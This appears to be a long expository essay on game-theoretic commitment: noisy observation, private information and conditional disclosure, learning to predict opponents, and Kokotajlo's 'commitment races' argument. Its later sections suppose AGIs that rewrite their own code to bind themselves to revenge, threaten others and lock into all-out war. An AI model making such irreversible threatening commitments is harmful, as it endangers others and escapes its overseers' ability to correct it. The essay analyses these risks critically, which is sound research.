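Now suppose both players know each other's payoffs, but the follower sometimes misreads the leader's move. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise of this kind eliminates the first mover's advantage. Turocy (2016) works through Bagwell's example in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. Each player chooses S or C, and the leader's payoff again comes first.

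| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

A follower who sees the leader's move perfectly does best to copy it, so the leader plays S and gets 5. Now suppose the follower misreads her move one time in a hundred. If he is sure that she plays S, he will treat any sign of C as an error and play S anyway. But then she could switch to C and get 6, so he can't be sure that she plays S. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, both play C and the leader gets 4, the same as she would get without commitment.

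Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on excluding randomised strategies. In one equilibrium of the same game, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. When the follower sees C, it is equally likely to be a real C or a misreading, so he is willing to randomise. He then answers with C a little over half the time, which is just enough to stop the leader from preferring C. She averages about 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. Turocy calculates that an equilibrium with a high chance of S exists as long as the follower reads her move correctly at least three quarters of the time.

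That is a good answer to the claim that noise must destroy the leader's advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that she will get it. The equilibrium in which both play C still exists, as does a third in which she plays S only 1 per cent of the time and gets an average payoff of about 4.01. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the positive result by showing that in nearly all games, at least one outcome that is possible without noise has a close counterpart when the noise is small. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) finds exceptions in which the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier who sets its price.

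The kind of noise matters too. Bagwell's argument only works if every signal is possible after every action, because the follower can then attribute any unexpected signal to error. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) considers two competing firms, where the second sees the first firm's output with an error of limited size. If the limit is small enough, the first firm keeps its advantage, because the second firm can't mistake a large enough deviation for an error.

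Making the follower give up a little of its payoff to see the leader's move can undermine commitment as much as noise does. A follower who is certain what the leader has done won't give up anything to check, and a leader whose move nobody checks has no reason to keep to it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games this small loss leaves both players with the payoffs they would have had if the leader's move were invisible. Commitment becomes valuable again if the players are less than fully rational.

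In Chicken, noise has a different effect. "Ann dares and Bob yields" survives because it is an equilibrium even without commitment. But noise also brings back the equilibrium that Ann's commitment was meant to rule out. In that equilibrium, Bob dares regardless of what he thinks he saw, and Ann, expecting this, keeps her steering wheel.

A randomised commitment is especially hard to observe, since a single action doesn't reveal a probability. Conitzer (2016) notes in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that the attacker in a security game is usually assumed to watch the defender many times before acting. Other drivers would also need to watch Ann many times to verify her threat to dare with probability 0.11. An onlooker who watched her meet ten daring drivers would have a 31 per cent chance of seeing her yield to all of them. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) gives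 an example in which limited observation completely removes the advantage of commitment. A predictor who can read Ann's policy directly doesn't have this problem.

### Private information and war

Agents who can make perfectly visible, binding commitments may still fight if one of them knows something the other doesn't. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who in 1995 gave two explanations for wars between rational states. One is that they can't credibly commit to a peaceful alternative, a problem that the ability to commit removes. The other, which remains even when they can commit, is that they have reasons to misrepresent private information, such as their military strength.

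Their example concerns two countries and a disputed territory. In a version with made-up numbers, the territory is worth 1 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so it expects 0.6 or 0.2 from fighting. Country 1 thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that country 2 is strong, and makes a single offer. If it offers 0.6, both types accept and it keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when the weak type accepts and expects 0.2 when the strong type fights, for an average of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. It therefore makes the low offer, which leads to war a quarter of the time.

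The war is wasteful because it gives the strong country, country 2, 0.6 and country 1 0.2, when a division of 0.7 and 0.3 would have been better for both. Even if both sides could fully commit to that division, country 1 has no reason to offer it unless it knows that country 2 is strong. Country 2 can't solve this by saying it is strong, because a weak country would say the same.

Proof would help, because a strong country could admit inspectors and country 1 would then know to raise its offer. In many models with verifiable evidence, agents with good news reveal it, others then take silence as bad news, and eventually everybody's information comes out. The same reasoning applies to Ann. If reckless drivers, and no one else, could prove that they were reckless, they would do so to avoid a crash, and Ann could safely dare against any driver who offered no proof.

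DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a case where this fails. Country 2 has a weak point, and inspectors who came to measure its strength would also learn where the weak point is. That knowledge would make a surprise attack, otherwise too risky, worthwhile for country 1. If the attack would reduce country 2's payoff by 0.2, a strong country 2 that admitted inspectors and accepted an offer of 0.6 would end with 0.4. It does better by refusing the inspectors and fighting.

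### Disclosing only to those who have committed

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making the disclosure conditional. Country 2 could commit to admitting inspectors only if country 1 had committed to an agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. Anyone who deviates learns nothing and faces punishment from the others. They prove that such commitments can support any achievable outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure under punishment. These outcomes include efficient ones that ordinary disclosure can't support.

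They also describe computer programs that could carry out the arrangement by simulating one another. If each program always had to wait for the other's output, neither would ever finish. Each therefore has a small probability of cooperating without simulating the other, and a shared random signal ensures that they do this together. This gives players a slight incentive to cheat. If the probability is 1 per cent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

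This is a strong result, but it requires a great deal of transparency. Each party has to show that the program it reveals is the one that controls its behavior, without revealing the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest, as one option, putting copies of both agents in a sealed box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what their commitments allow. They acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems at the time had the necessary abilities. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. The proof also assumes that both countries agree beforehand on how likely each type is, and it doesn't determine which of many possible divisions they should choose.

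A commitment to disclose can also fail because the audience doesn't know what the person making it is able to do. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, by Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), a sender publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and publish only the results she likes. If she would be tempted to do this, and the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments she can run, she can't get the payoff she would have had under full commitment.

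### Stubborn opponents

A simple population model shows how drivers who are reckless by nature could persist even though crashes are so harmful. Suppose ordinary drivers yield to everyone, reckless drivers always dare, and whichever kind has the higher average payoff becomes more common. The two kinds do equally well when one driver in 19 is reckless, the same proportion at which Ann was indifferent between daring and yielding in the original game. The reckless share grows when it is below that level and shrinks when it is above it, so it settles at about 5 per cent of the population.

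A few stubborn people can also change how everyone else behaves. Suppose two people are dividing a sum of 1, and each demands 0.6 and offers the other 0.4. Each has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn, in which case he will never accept less than 0.6. An ordinary bargainer can give in at any time, but each day of delay reduces the value of an agreement by 1 per cent.

An ordinary bargainer holds out because the other side might mistake him for a stubborn one, who never gives in. Giving in now would get him 0.4, and waiting another day would reduce that by 0.004. He gains 0.2 if the other side gives in first, so he is willing to wait if there is at least a 2 per cent chance of that each day. In equilibrium, each side gives in at about that rate, and anyone still holding out after roughly 150 days must be stubborn. The ordinary bargainer expects only 0.4, because he would do equally well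 by giving in at once. An even split would have given him 0.5.

It helps to seem more stubborn than the other side. If one person has a 10 per cent chance of being stubborn and the other has a 5 per cent chance, the second gives in immediately half the time. Otherwise, the first would sooner reach the point where he would already have given in unless he was stubborn. The second would then know that the first was stubborn and have no reason to keep holding out.

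The same kind of imitation can earn a reputation over many meetings if observers recognise which stubborn type they are seeing. *Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions* (2020) considers a long-lived player who may be one of several types, each committed to its own plan. If the opponents' best reply to her ideal commitment depends on a fact they don't know, no plan she can imitate guarantees her the full benefit regardless of which other committed types might exist.

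## How far interactions can be predicted before they occur

Ann's best commitment depends on how Bob will respond to it, so she would like to predict his response before they meet. Often she knows too little about him to do so. In some games, even two players who know everything about each other's aims can't both predict what the other will do.

*Matching pennies* is the standard example. Ann and Bob each lay down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. Ann wins 1 from Bob if the coins match and loses 1 to him if they don't. Suppose each predicts the other's move exactly and picks the best reply. If Bob is going to play heads, Ann plays heads. Bob foresees this and plays tails, so Ann plays tails too, and Bob goes back to heads. In each of the four pairs of moves, the loser could have won by turning their own coin over, so if both players choose the best reply to the move they predict,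 at least one of them must have predicted wrongly.

In Chicken, two pairs of moves are consistent with perfect prediction on both sides. Either Ann dares and Bob yields, or Ann yields and Bob dares. If Ann expects the first pair and Bob expects the second, both dare and they crash.

### Moves and odds

Randomising removes the contradiction in matching pennies. If both players toss fair coins, neither can do better by changing strategy, and each can predict the odds of the other's next move but not the move itself. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) therefore call a prediction good if its probabilities are close to the actual ones.

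In matching pennies, Bob can announce that he plays 50:50 without losing anything by it. But if he plays heads 60 per cent of the time and Ann finds out, she can always play heads and win 0.2 per round on average. In Chicken without commitments, Ann only needs to know how likely Bob is to dare to choose her move, not in which meetings he will do it.

Bob may also be hard to predict because Ann has never seen him drive, or because working out what he will do takes too long. More data and faster computers reduce these problems, but two players of matching pennies still can't both predict each other exactly.

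### The cost of simulation

Suppose Ann has a copy of Bob's program. After ten rounds of matching pennies, she can find the odds of his eleventh move by running the program on the record of those rounds. Before the first round, if Bob randomises and she hasn't chosen her own moves, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) records that could arise. Predicting his whole policy in advance therefore takes far more computation than predicting one move at a time.

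Bob's program may also run Ann's. If each runs the other from start to finish, neither finishes. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs had to avoid this problem. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes it as the general problem with simulation, which fails when two programs each depend on the other's output.

Ann could cut the reasoning short, but then her answer depends on where she stops. If she starts by guessing that Bob will play heads, she plays heads. If she allows for his reply to that, she plays tails, and one more round brings her back to heads. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to guess which of two cups Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley will think Vizzini thinks.

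When agents predict each other, each prediction can depend on the other agent's prediction, which creates a regress. Some multi-agent learning algorithms stop after one step, estimating how an agent's actions will affect what the others learn. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), these algorithms often implicitly assume that the others aren't making the same kind of estimate. Programs can sometimes avoid the regress by reasoning about each other's code without running it.

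### A grain of truth

If Ann can't calculate what Bob will do, she may be able to learn it by playing against him many times. Suppose she starts with a prior over the policies he might follow for the whole series of rounds. Her prior contains a *grain of truth* if it assigns positive probability to the policy he actually follows.

The grain of truth, meaning the prior probability an agent gives to the other agent's actual policy, can be small. Suppose Bob always plays heads, and Ann gives this policy a prior probability of 0.001 and gives a fair coin 0.999. Each head doubles the odds in favour of "always heads". After ten heads she considers the two policies about equally likely, and after twenty the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the right one. If the grain were half as large, she would need one more round to reach the same odds.

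The reason this works in general is a simple inequality. If w is the prior probability that Ann gives to Bob's actual policy, then for any record of his moves, given her own,

$$P_{\text{Ann}}(\text{record}) \;\ge\; w \cdot P_{\text{actual}}(\text{record}).$$

If Bob doesn't randomise, the record that occurs has an actual probability of 1, so the product of the probabilities Ann gave to each of his moves just before he made it is never less than w. This product at least halves every time she gives his actual move a probability of 1/2 or less. With w = 0.001, that can happen at most nine times, however long they play.

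But the bound doesn't limit when the bad forecasts occur. If Bob's policy is to play heads a thousand times and then switch to tails, Ann may be almost certain of heads in round 1,001.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict the future course of play if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually chosen. If they also know their own payoffs and maximise their expected payoff, play comes to resemble an equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem assumes that everyone sees every move, but the players don't need to know each other's payoffs. It doesn't explain how they come to have compatible beliefs, and it sets no fixed limit on how many rounds learning takes.

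*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which each player's prior can include the policy the other actually follows. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The payoffs are the ones used earlier: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. If Ann is sure that Bob will start defecting in round ten, and she values all rounds equally, her best reply is to start in round nine. Bob's prior can include this policy because it is of the same kind. Depending on their priors, the two end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

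Adding one policy to the list can break the example. If the players also consider tit-for-tat possible (cooperating first, then copying the other's last move), a player can do better by returning to cooperation after a defection. None of the policies on the original list does that, so the best reply is no longer one the other player had considered.

### Why broad beliefs tend to miss the best reply

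*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that this difficulty is widespread. Its example is matching pennies between players who each consider three strategies possible: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss in every round. Each player would learn to predict any of the three. But if Ann, who wins by matching, sees Bob play heads in the first round, she knows he isn't playing "always tails", so she should play heads from then on. If she sees tails, she should play tails from then on. This strategy of repeating Bob's first move isn't one of the three, so Bob has given it zero probability.

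Suppose Ann opens with heads and Bob with tails, and Ann plays tails in every later round. In the second round, Bob has seen her play heads and wants to mismatch, so he plays tails again and loses. Her switch from heads to tails rules out both constant strategies, so he is now certain that she is tossing a fair coin, and he remains certain even after she has played a hundred tails in a row. Since every reply to a fair coin is equally good, he may keep playing tails and losing forever.

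One could add Ann's strategy to the list of possibilities. But if the list is meant to express caution, it should also include the mirror image of her strategy and other simple variations on it, and the best reply to the longer list is more complicated again. Nachbar makes this precise with a condition he calls *neutrality*. Roughly, a set of strategies is neutral if

- it doesn't depend on the payoffs, and it treats the two players, and heads and tails, alike;
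- it still contains a strategy after a trivial change, such as swapping heads and tails;
- it doesn't shrink when a player gets more possible actions;
- for every randomised strategy in it, it also contains a deterministic one that makes only moves the randomised one might have made.

The strategies that a computer program of limited length can carry out are a typical neutral set. Nachbar proves that in repeated games where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy and both are sufficiently impatient, no beliefs would both let the players learn to predict any strategies in the set and give each player a best reply in the set. In matching pennies and some other familiar games, this holds however patient the players are.

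The proof uses the same idea as the example. For any deterministic strategy Ann might follow, neutrality implies that Bob's set contains a strategy that beats it in every round. If Ann can learn to predict Bob's strategy, she will notice that she is losing and change her play, so her original strategy wasn't a best reply. Randomising doesn't help, because a randomised strategy can be a best reply only if all its deterministic versions are.

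Treating every strategy as possible does not help either. Nachbar points out that for any prediction method, there is an opponent who defeats it by always choosing the action the method rates as less likely. If the method gives heads a probability of 0.3, this opponent plays heads. The forecast is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 in every round.

Nachbar argues that caution alone doesn't produce suitable beliefs, so the players' beliefs must already be compatible to some extent before the first round. He doesn't claim that players must fail to predict each other, or even that they are likely to fail. Players who start in equilibrium both predict each other and optimise. He proved a more general version of the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003).

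Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies in the set, not every strategy in it. With this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where both players want to settle on the same convention.

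### When each player's payoffs are private

Foster and Young's result doesn't depend on the players' priors. In their version of matching pennies, the winner gets a treat instead of a dollar. If both play heads, Bob buys Ann an ice cream, and if both play tails, he buys her a milkshake. If Ann plays heads and Bob plays tails, she buys him a coke, and if she plays tails and he plays heads, she buys him a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes the treats, much as Ann didn't know Bob's type in the earlier example.

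Both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises, as explained at the start. But a perfectly rational player randomises only if both moves look exactly equally good. Suppose a coke is worth 1.1 to Bob, chips are worth 1, and losing is worth 0. If he thinks Ann will play heads with probability p, tails is worth 1.1p to him and heads is worth 1 − p. These are equal only at p = 10/21, or about 0.476, so if he forecasts 0.48, he plays tails for certain. If Ann is a good predictor, she then plays tails for certain too, which makes his forecast badly wrong.

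Bob's forecast depends only on his initial beliefs and the moves so far, so in any given round there are only finitely many forecasts he could hold. His payoffs could be any numbers within a range, so the probability that one of those forecasts leaves him exactly indifferent between moves is zero. The proof is longer for players who care about later rounds, but it also ends with a condition that the payoffs have zero probability of meeting exactly.

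The full theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives each action some probability. Small random amounts, drawn once from a continuous distribution, shift the payoffs. If the players are perfectly rational, discount later rounds, and learn only from each other's actions, then for almost all of the resulting payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other. Play also fails to come close to an equilibrium.

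This result relies heavily on perfect rationality. It doesn't apply if Bob tosses a coin whenever two moves look nearly equal to him. Drivers in Chicken may also still be able to learn to predict each other, because "Ann dares and Bob yields" remains an equilibrium after a small change in payoffs and doesn't require either driver to be indifferent between moves. Foster and Young add that an observer may see regularities that the players can't use. In some learning models, for example, the frequencies of heads and tails approach 50:50 although neither player ever randomises.

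### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

More than twenty years after Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, Leike and colleagues constructed the first large class of strategies with a grain of truth. They used a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do. A program can query the oracle about whether the probability that program T outputs 1 on a given input is greater than p. The oracle answers yes if it is greater and no if it is smaller. T may consult the same oracle while it runs, so some queries are about the effects of the oracle's own answers.

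The oracle can answer consistently even about a program built to contradict its answers. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q is more than 1/2, the oracle has to answer yes every time, but then q = 1 and the program never outputs 1. If 1 − q is less than 1/2, the oracle has to answer no every time, but then q = 0 and the program always outputs 1. The only consistent value is q = 1/2. The definition allows this because an oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the threshold p in the query, which here is 1/2.

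In matching pennies, two programs that make queries about each other and choose their best responses arrive at 50:50 in the same way, without either having to run the other. A program can find the other's odds to any precision by making queries with different values of p.

The class consists of every policy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including all ordinary computable policies. A player can form a prior over the whole class, and because the oracle breaks exact ties at random, a best reply to that prior is also in the class. Each player's prior can therefore include the others' best replies.

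Both impossibility theorems are correct, but they rely on conditions that this construction doesn't meet. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the class isn't neutral in Nachbar's sense, because some of its randomised policies have no deterministic counterpart in it. Foster and Young's proof requires that payoffs can take any value in a range, whereas this construction allows only payoffs that a program can compute.

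What the players eventually learn depends on whether they know the game. Bayesian players who know the game and play it repeatedly approach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues said in 2016 that this followed directly from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, say that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove this case, and they give a proof.

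Bayesian players who don't know what game they are in may never reach equilibrium. In Leike and colleagues' example, Ann repeats heads, heads, tails while Bob always plays heads. She wins two rounds out of three, though she could win all of them, and he wins only one in three. Neither changes, because each has a dogmatic prior of the kind described earlier and is almost certain that departing from the pattern would end all future rewards.

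*Thompson sampling* avoids this. From time to time, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. This makes it explore more than a Bayesian agent would. If all the agents do this in a computable environment, the probability that each is playing close to a best reply approaches 1, even if they didn't know at first that other agents existed.

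### Why nobody can use the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues show that a program can approximate one through a series of guesses that converge on the right answers, but nobody can tell how close a given guess is. The program searches through tables of possible answers, discards those it finds inconsistent, and extends the rest to more questions with greater precision. At the precision the method uses, there are about 10³⁰ possible tables for the first ten questions alone.

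All the players also have to use the same oracle. In Chicken, one oracle could be consistent with "Ann dares and Bob yields" and another with the reverse. If Ann consulted the first and Bob the second, both would dare. A shared oracle therefore settles in advance which equilibrium the players will expect, and that is much of what they needed to predict. Wyeth and colleagues admit that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

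### Predicting others from oneself

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles for agents that also predict their own actions. These agents have beliefs about whole "universes" that include themselves, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. Since an agent of this kind is part of what it predicts, its own actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Agents may be similar because they share an origin, as AI systems built from the same base model do, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem.

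Suppose Ann plays the prisoner's dilemma against an agent that matches her choice with probability s, whichever choice she makes. If she treats her choice as evidence, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s), so she should cooperate if s is above 5/7. If she plays Chicken against an exact copy of herself, she should yield, because they crash if both dare and get −0.5 each if both yield.

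This kind of prediction is unusually useful for early commitments because it is available before the first meeting. But it depends on a disputed view of choice. Meulemans and colleagues' agents follow *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action with the best expected outcome, counting the action itself as evidence about the world. A causal reasoner objects that Ann's choice doesn't affect what her copy does, so she should defect whatever she expects the copy to do.

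Meulemans and colleagues prove that if their agents have a grain of truth, they approach a state in which each acts optimally given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. They also show that a prior favouring simple universes makes an agent expect some similarity, since two similar agents take less information to describe than two different ones. Ann can't infer from this how similar Bob in particular is to her, because it only supports expecting similarity on average.

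### Learning after the commitment

The convergence results all describe what happens after many rounds. An agent that commits before the first round has only its prior, and the theorems don't guarantee that the prior's forecasts will be accurate then. In the example with the grain of 0.001, Ann needed ten rounds to consider the truth as likely as the alternative. If the game is Chicken, one bad forecast in those ten rounds could kill her.

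Even a long history may not show Ann how Bob would respond to a move she has never made. Suppose they have met a thousand times, and he has always dared and she has always yielded. Each predicts the other perfectly, and neither can gain by changing strategy if the other doesn't. But Ann has never thrown out her steering wheel, so she hasn't seen how Bob would respond if she did. Nachbar notes that players in Kalai and Lehrer's setting can predict the actual course of play and still be wrong about what would happen if someone departed from it. Similarly, Leike and colleagues say their agents typically don't learn to predict what would follow histories they never see.

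A visible commitment makes prediction easier for the other side. Once Ann's policy is fixed, Bob no longer has to predict someone who is predicting him, so the regress ends. Committing helps Ann in Chicken, but in matching pennies a commitment to heads would lose every round. She therefore has to know which kind of situation she is in, and how Bob will reply, before she can benefit from committing.

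Ann could instead commit to a policy that begins with learning, such as "yield for twenty rounds, then choose a fixed strategy based on what Bob has done". This is often sensible if there will be many rounds and little is at stake in the early ones. But she may lose her chance to move first, because Bob can make his own commitment during those twenty rounds.

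## Why agents may race to commit, and whether they must

Ann can keep her chance to move first by committing at once, but then she doesn't know how Bob will respond. Bob faces the same choice. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that agents in this position may all rush to commit, and that the result can be disastrous for everyone.

### The argument in four steps

The argument concerns agents that choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists and stresses that they don't care how a situation came about. If Bob disables his brakes to frighten Ann, she responds exactly as she would if his brakes had failed by accident. The argument then runs as follows:

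1. Such an agent adapts to any commitment it learns of. Ann swerves once she knows that Bob can't.
2. An agent that commits before the other has committed therefore gains at the other's expense.
3. An agent can learn of a commitment just by thinking about the other agent.
4. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has observed the others or thought much about them.

Kokotajlo describes these agents as both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats. Reputation usually restrains them. For example, a child who cares only about consequences may still refuse to hand over his lunch money because giving in would invite more bullying. The first step is therefore fairly weak among agents who meet often and know each other's past conduct, but stronger for a single meeting with very high stakes, such as a probe's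 arrival at an inhabited planet.

Programs illustrate the third step most easily. Suppose Bob's program examines Ann's, yields if she has already committed to daring, and commits to daring if she hasn't. If Ann studies his program before deciding, he finds her uncommitted and dares, so she yields and gets −1. If she commits to daring without studying it, he yields and she gets 0. But she can't tell that his program works this way unless she studies it, and if it always dares, she loses 10 by committing blindly.

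Kokotajlo compares the resulting loss to the centipede game, in which two players take turns with a pot of money. On each turn, a player can either take three quarters of the pot and leave the rest to the other, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles the pot. Suppose the pot holds 4 and Ann expects Bob to take his share on the next turn. She should take 3 now, because if she passes, Bob will take 6 of the 8 and leave her 2. Bob reasons the same way about her, so the game may end on the first turn. If they had passed six times first, even the smaller share would have been 64. Agents deciding when to commit would likewise both benefit from more time to learn and think, but each wants to commit just before the other does.

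An agent that becomes updateless makes many commitments at once, because it binds itself to everything that looks best under its current prior. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and says he is now glad he couldn't actually commit to anything.

### Who counts as earlier

In this argument, "earlier" refers to what each agent knows when it commits, and the date matters only indirectly. Suppose Bob will commit on Tuesday whatever Ann does, and Ann works this out on Monday, before committing to anything. She adapts to his commitment, so he has won the race before acting.

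Committing early helps an agent only if the other agent learns of the commitment before making its own. If Ann commits on Monday and Bob commits on Tuesday before hearing about it, they still crash.

Sometimes neither agent moves first in the strategic sense, even if one commits at an earlier date. Suppose a probe with fixed software takes a hundred years to reach its destination. Fifty years after launch, the inhabitants adopt a permanent rule about visitors, without knowing that the probe exists. Each side committed without knowing about the other, just as if they had chosen at the same moment.

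### When it pays to commit

A simple model shows when an agent should join the race. With the usual Chicken payoffs, suppose each driver either commits to daring or waits. A driver who waits finds out whether the other has committed, and yields if so. If both wait, both yield and get −0.5 each. (Tossing a coin for who goes first would be worth the same on average.)

Let q be the chance that the other driver commits. Committing is then worth −10q and waiting is worth −0.5 − 0.5q, so committing is better only if q is below 1/19. These are the same payoffs as for daring and yielding in the original game, so if both drivers must decide whether to commit without knowing the other's choice, they face that game again.

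An agent that expects many others to commit should therefore wait, which limits the incentive to race. If both drivers know the true q and neither can gain by changing strategy, each commits with probability 1/19 and averages −0.526 per encounter, with one crash in 361 encounters, as in the original game. That average is only 0.026 lower than if everyone waited.

Now suppose both drivers wrongly think q is 0.01. Each expects −0.1 from committing and −0.505 from waiting, so both commit and crash. Each ends up 9.5 points worse off than if both had waited, which is 361 times what drivers with accurate beliefs lose by racing.

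The results for populations between these extremes depend on how many drivers make this mistake. In the table, some drivers think q is below 1/19 and commit, and the rest wait.

| Share who commit | Encounters that end in a crash | Average for those who commit | Average for those who wait | Average loss from the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 19** | 1 in 361 | −0.53 | −0.53 | 0.03 |
| **1 in 5** | 1 in 25 | −2 | −0.6 | 0.38 |
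| **1 in 2** | 1 in 4 | −5 | −0.75 | 2.38 |
| **All** | All | −10 | – | 9.5 |

Nearly all of the harm in the lower rows comes from priors that underestimate q. Overestimating q does little harm, because the driver just waits and misses a gain of at most half a point.

So the argument for a disastrous race needs a reason to think that agents will underestimate q. Kokotajlo's reason is that they commit before they have thought enough. But ignorance alone doesn't make an agent expect a low q. If Ann understands why she is tempted to commit early, she should expect Bob to feel the same temptation, and raise her estimate of q. The agents most at risk of making this mistake are those that see the advantage of committing first but haven't yet considered that others see it too.

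### Two ideas of a fair split

Agents can also get into this trouble while trying to protect themselves from bullies. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences (AGIs) that think briefly about game theory, then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up locked into all-out war.

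The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both standard definitions of a fair bargain. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 100 units of fuel. Ann can use all of it, but Bob can use only 50 units. The product of their gains is highest when each gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives each of them two thirds of the most they could use, so Ann gets about 67 units and Bob about 33.

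If Ann has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob to the Nash solution, she demands 67 and he demands 50. Their demands total 117, and each sees the other as a bully. If each had adopted the other's principle, their demands would have totaled 83, leaving 17 units to share. Either principle would have worked if both had used it, so they would have gained by discussing which one to use before committing.

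### Whether agents would see it coming

One objection is that intelligent agents wouldn't make such stupid commitments, since even a human reader can foresee the war. Kokotajlo replies that an agent may have to choose its commitments before it becomes that wise. Agents have an incentive to commit sooner than would otherwise be best, so an agent may know less when it commits than the reader who criticises its choice.

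Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AGIs might differ. A person can rarely bind himself to lifelong revenge, whereas an AGI might do it by changing its code, and other AGIs might be able to verify the change. Some AGIs may be hard to retaliate against. AGIs may also care less about reputation if they don't expect to live among many powerful agents who would exploit a sign of weakness. Even people make brutal threats when no authority can stop them.

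These are good reasons not to rely on the human record, but an agent that can bind itself may not want to. An agent that knows it can never undo a commitment has more reason to hesitate than a person who can break a promise. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, and says he isn't certain the problem is big.

Another objection is that an AGI gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments for acting immediately, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. In the model above, committing early is sensible when q is low, so an agent could reason well and still make this mistake if it underestimated q.

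### Refusing some of the time

A more constructive answer is to make early demands unprofitable. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide 100, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A consequentialist responder accepts any offer above zero, so a proposer who knows this can keep nearly everything.

The responder can stop this by refusing every offer below 50, but then she gets nothing whenever someone makes a low offer. Samin's *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes a milder policy from a work of fiction by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the proposer demands 60, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. At 0.83, the proposer averages 49.8, slightly less than the 50 he would get from a fair offer, and the responder averages 33.2.

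In general, if the proposer demands d, where d is more than 50, the responder accepts with a probability just under 50/d:

| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| **60** | 0.83 | 49.8 | 33.2 |
| **75** | 0.66 | 49.5 | 16.5 |
| **90** | 0.55 | 49.5 | 5.5 |

The policy makes greedy demands unprofitable but loses little when the disagreement is small. If the proposer believes that 55 is fair, the two still agree about nine times in ten. Ann's threat to dare with a small probability works the same way in Chicken.

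Negotiations that continue after a refusal are harder. Suppose the proposer demands 90 and, if the responder refuses, offers an even split. If she accepts fair second offers, he gets 90 with a probability of about 5/9 and 50 otherwise, for an average of about 72. She can prevent this by ignoring all later offers. But a proposer may have an honest reason to come back, for example because a deal he hoped to make elsewhere fell through, and if she ignores him then, they both lose a good agreement.

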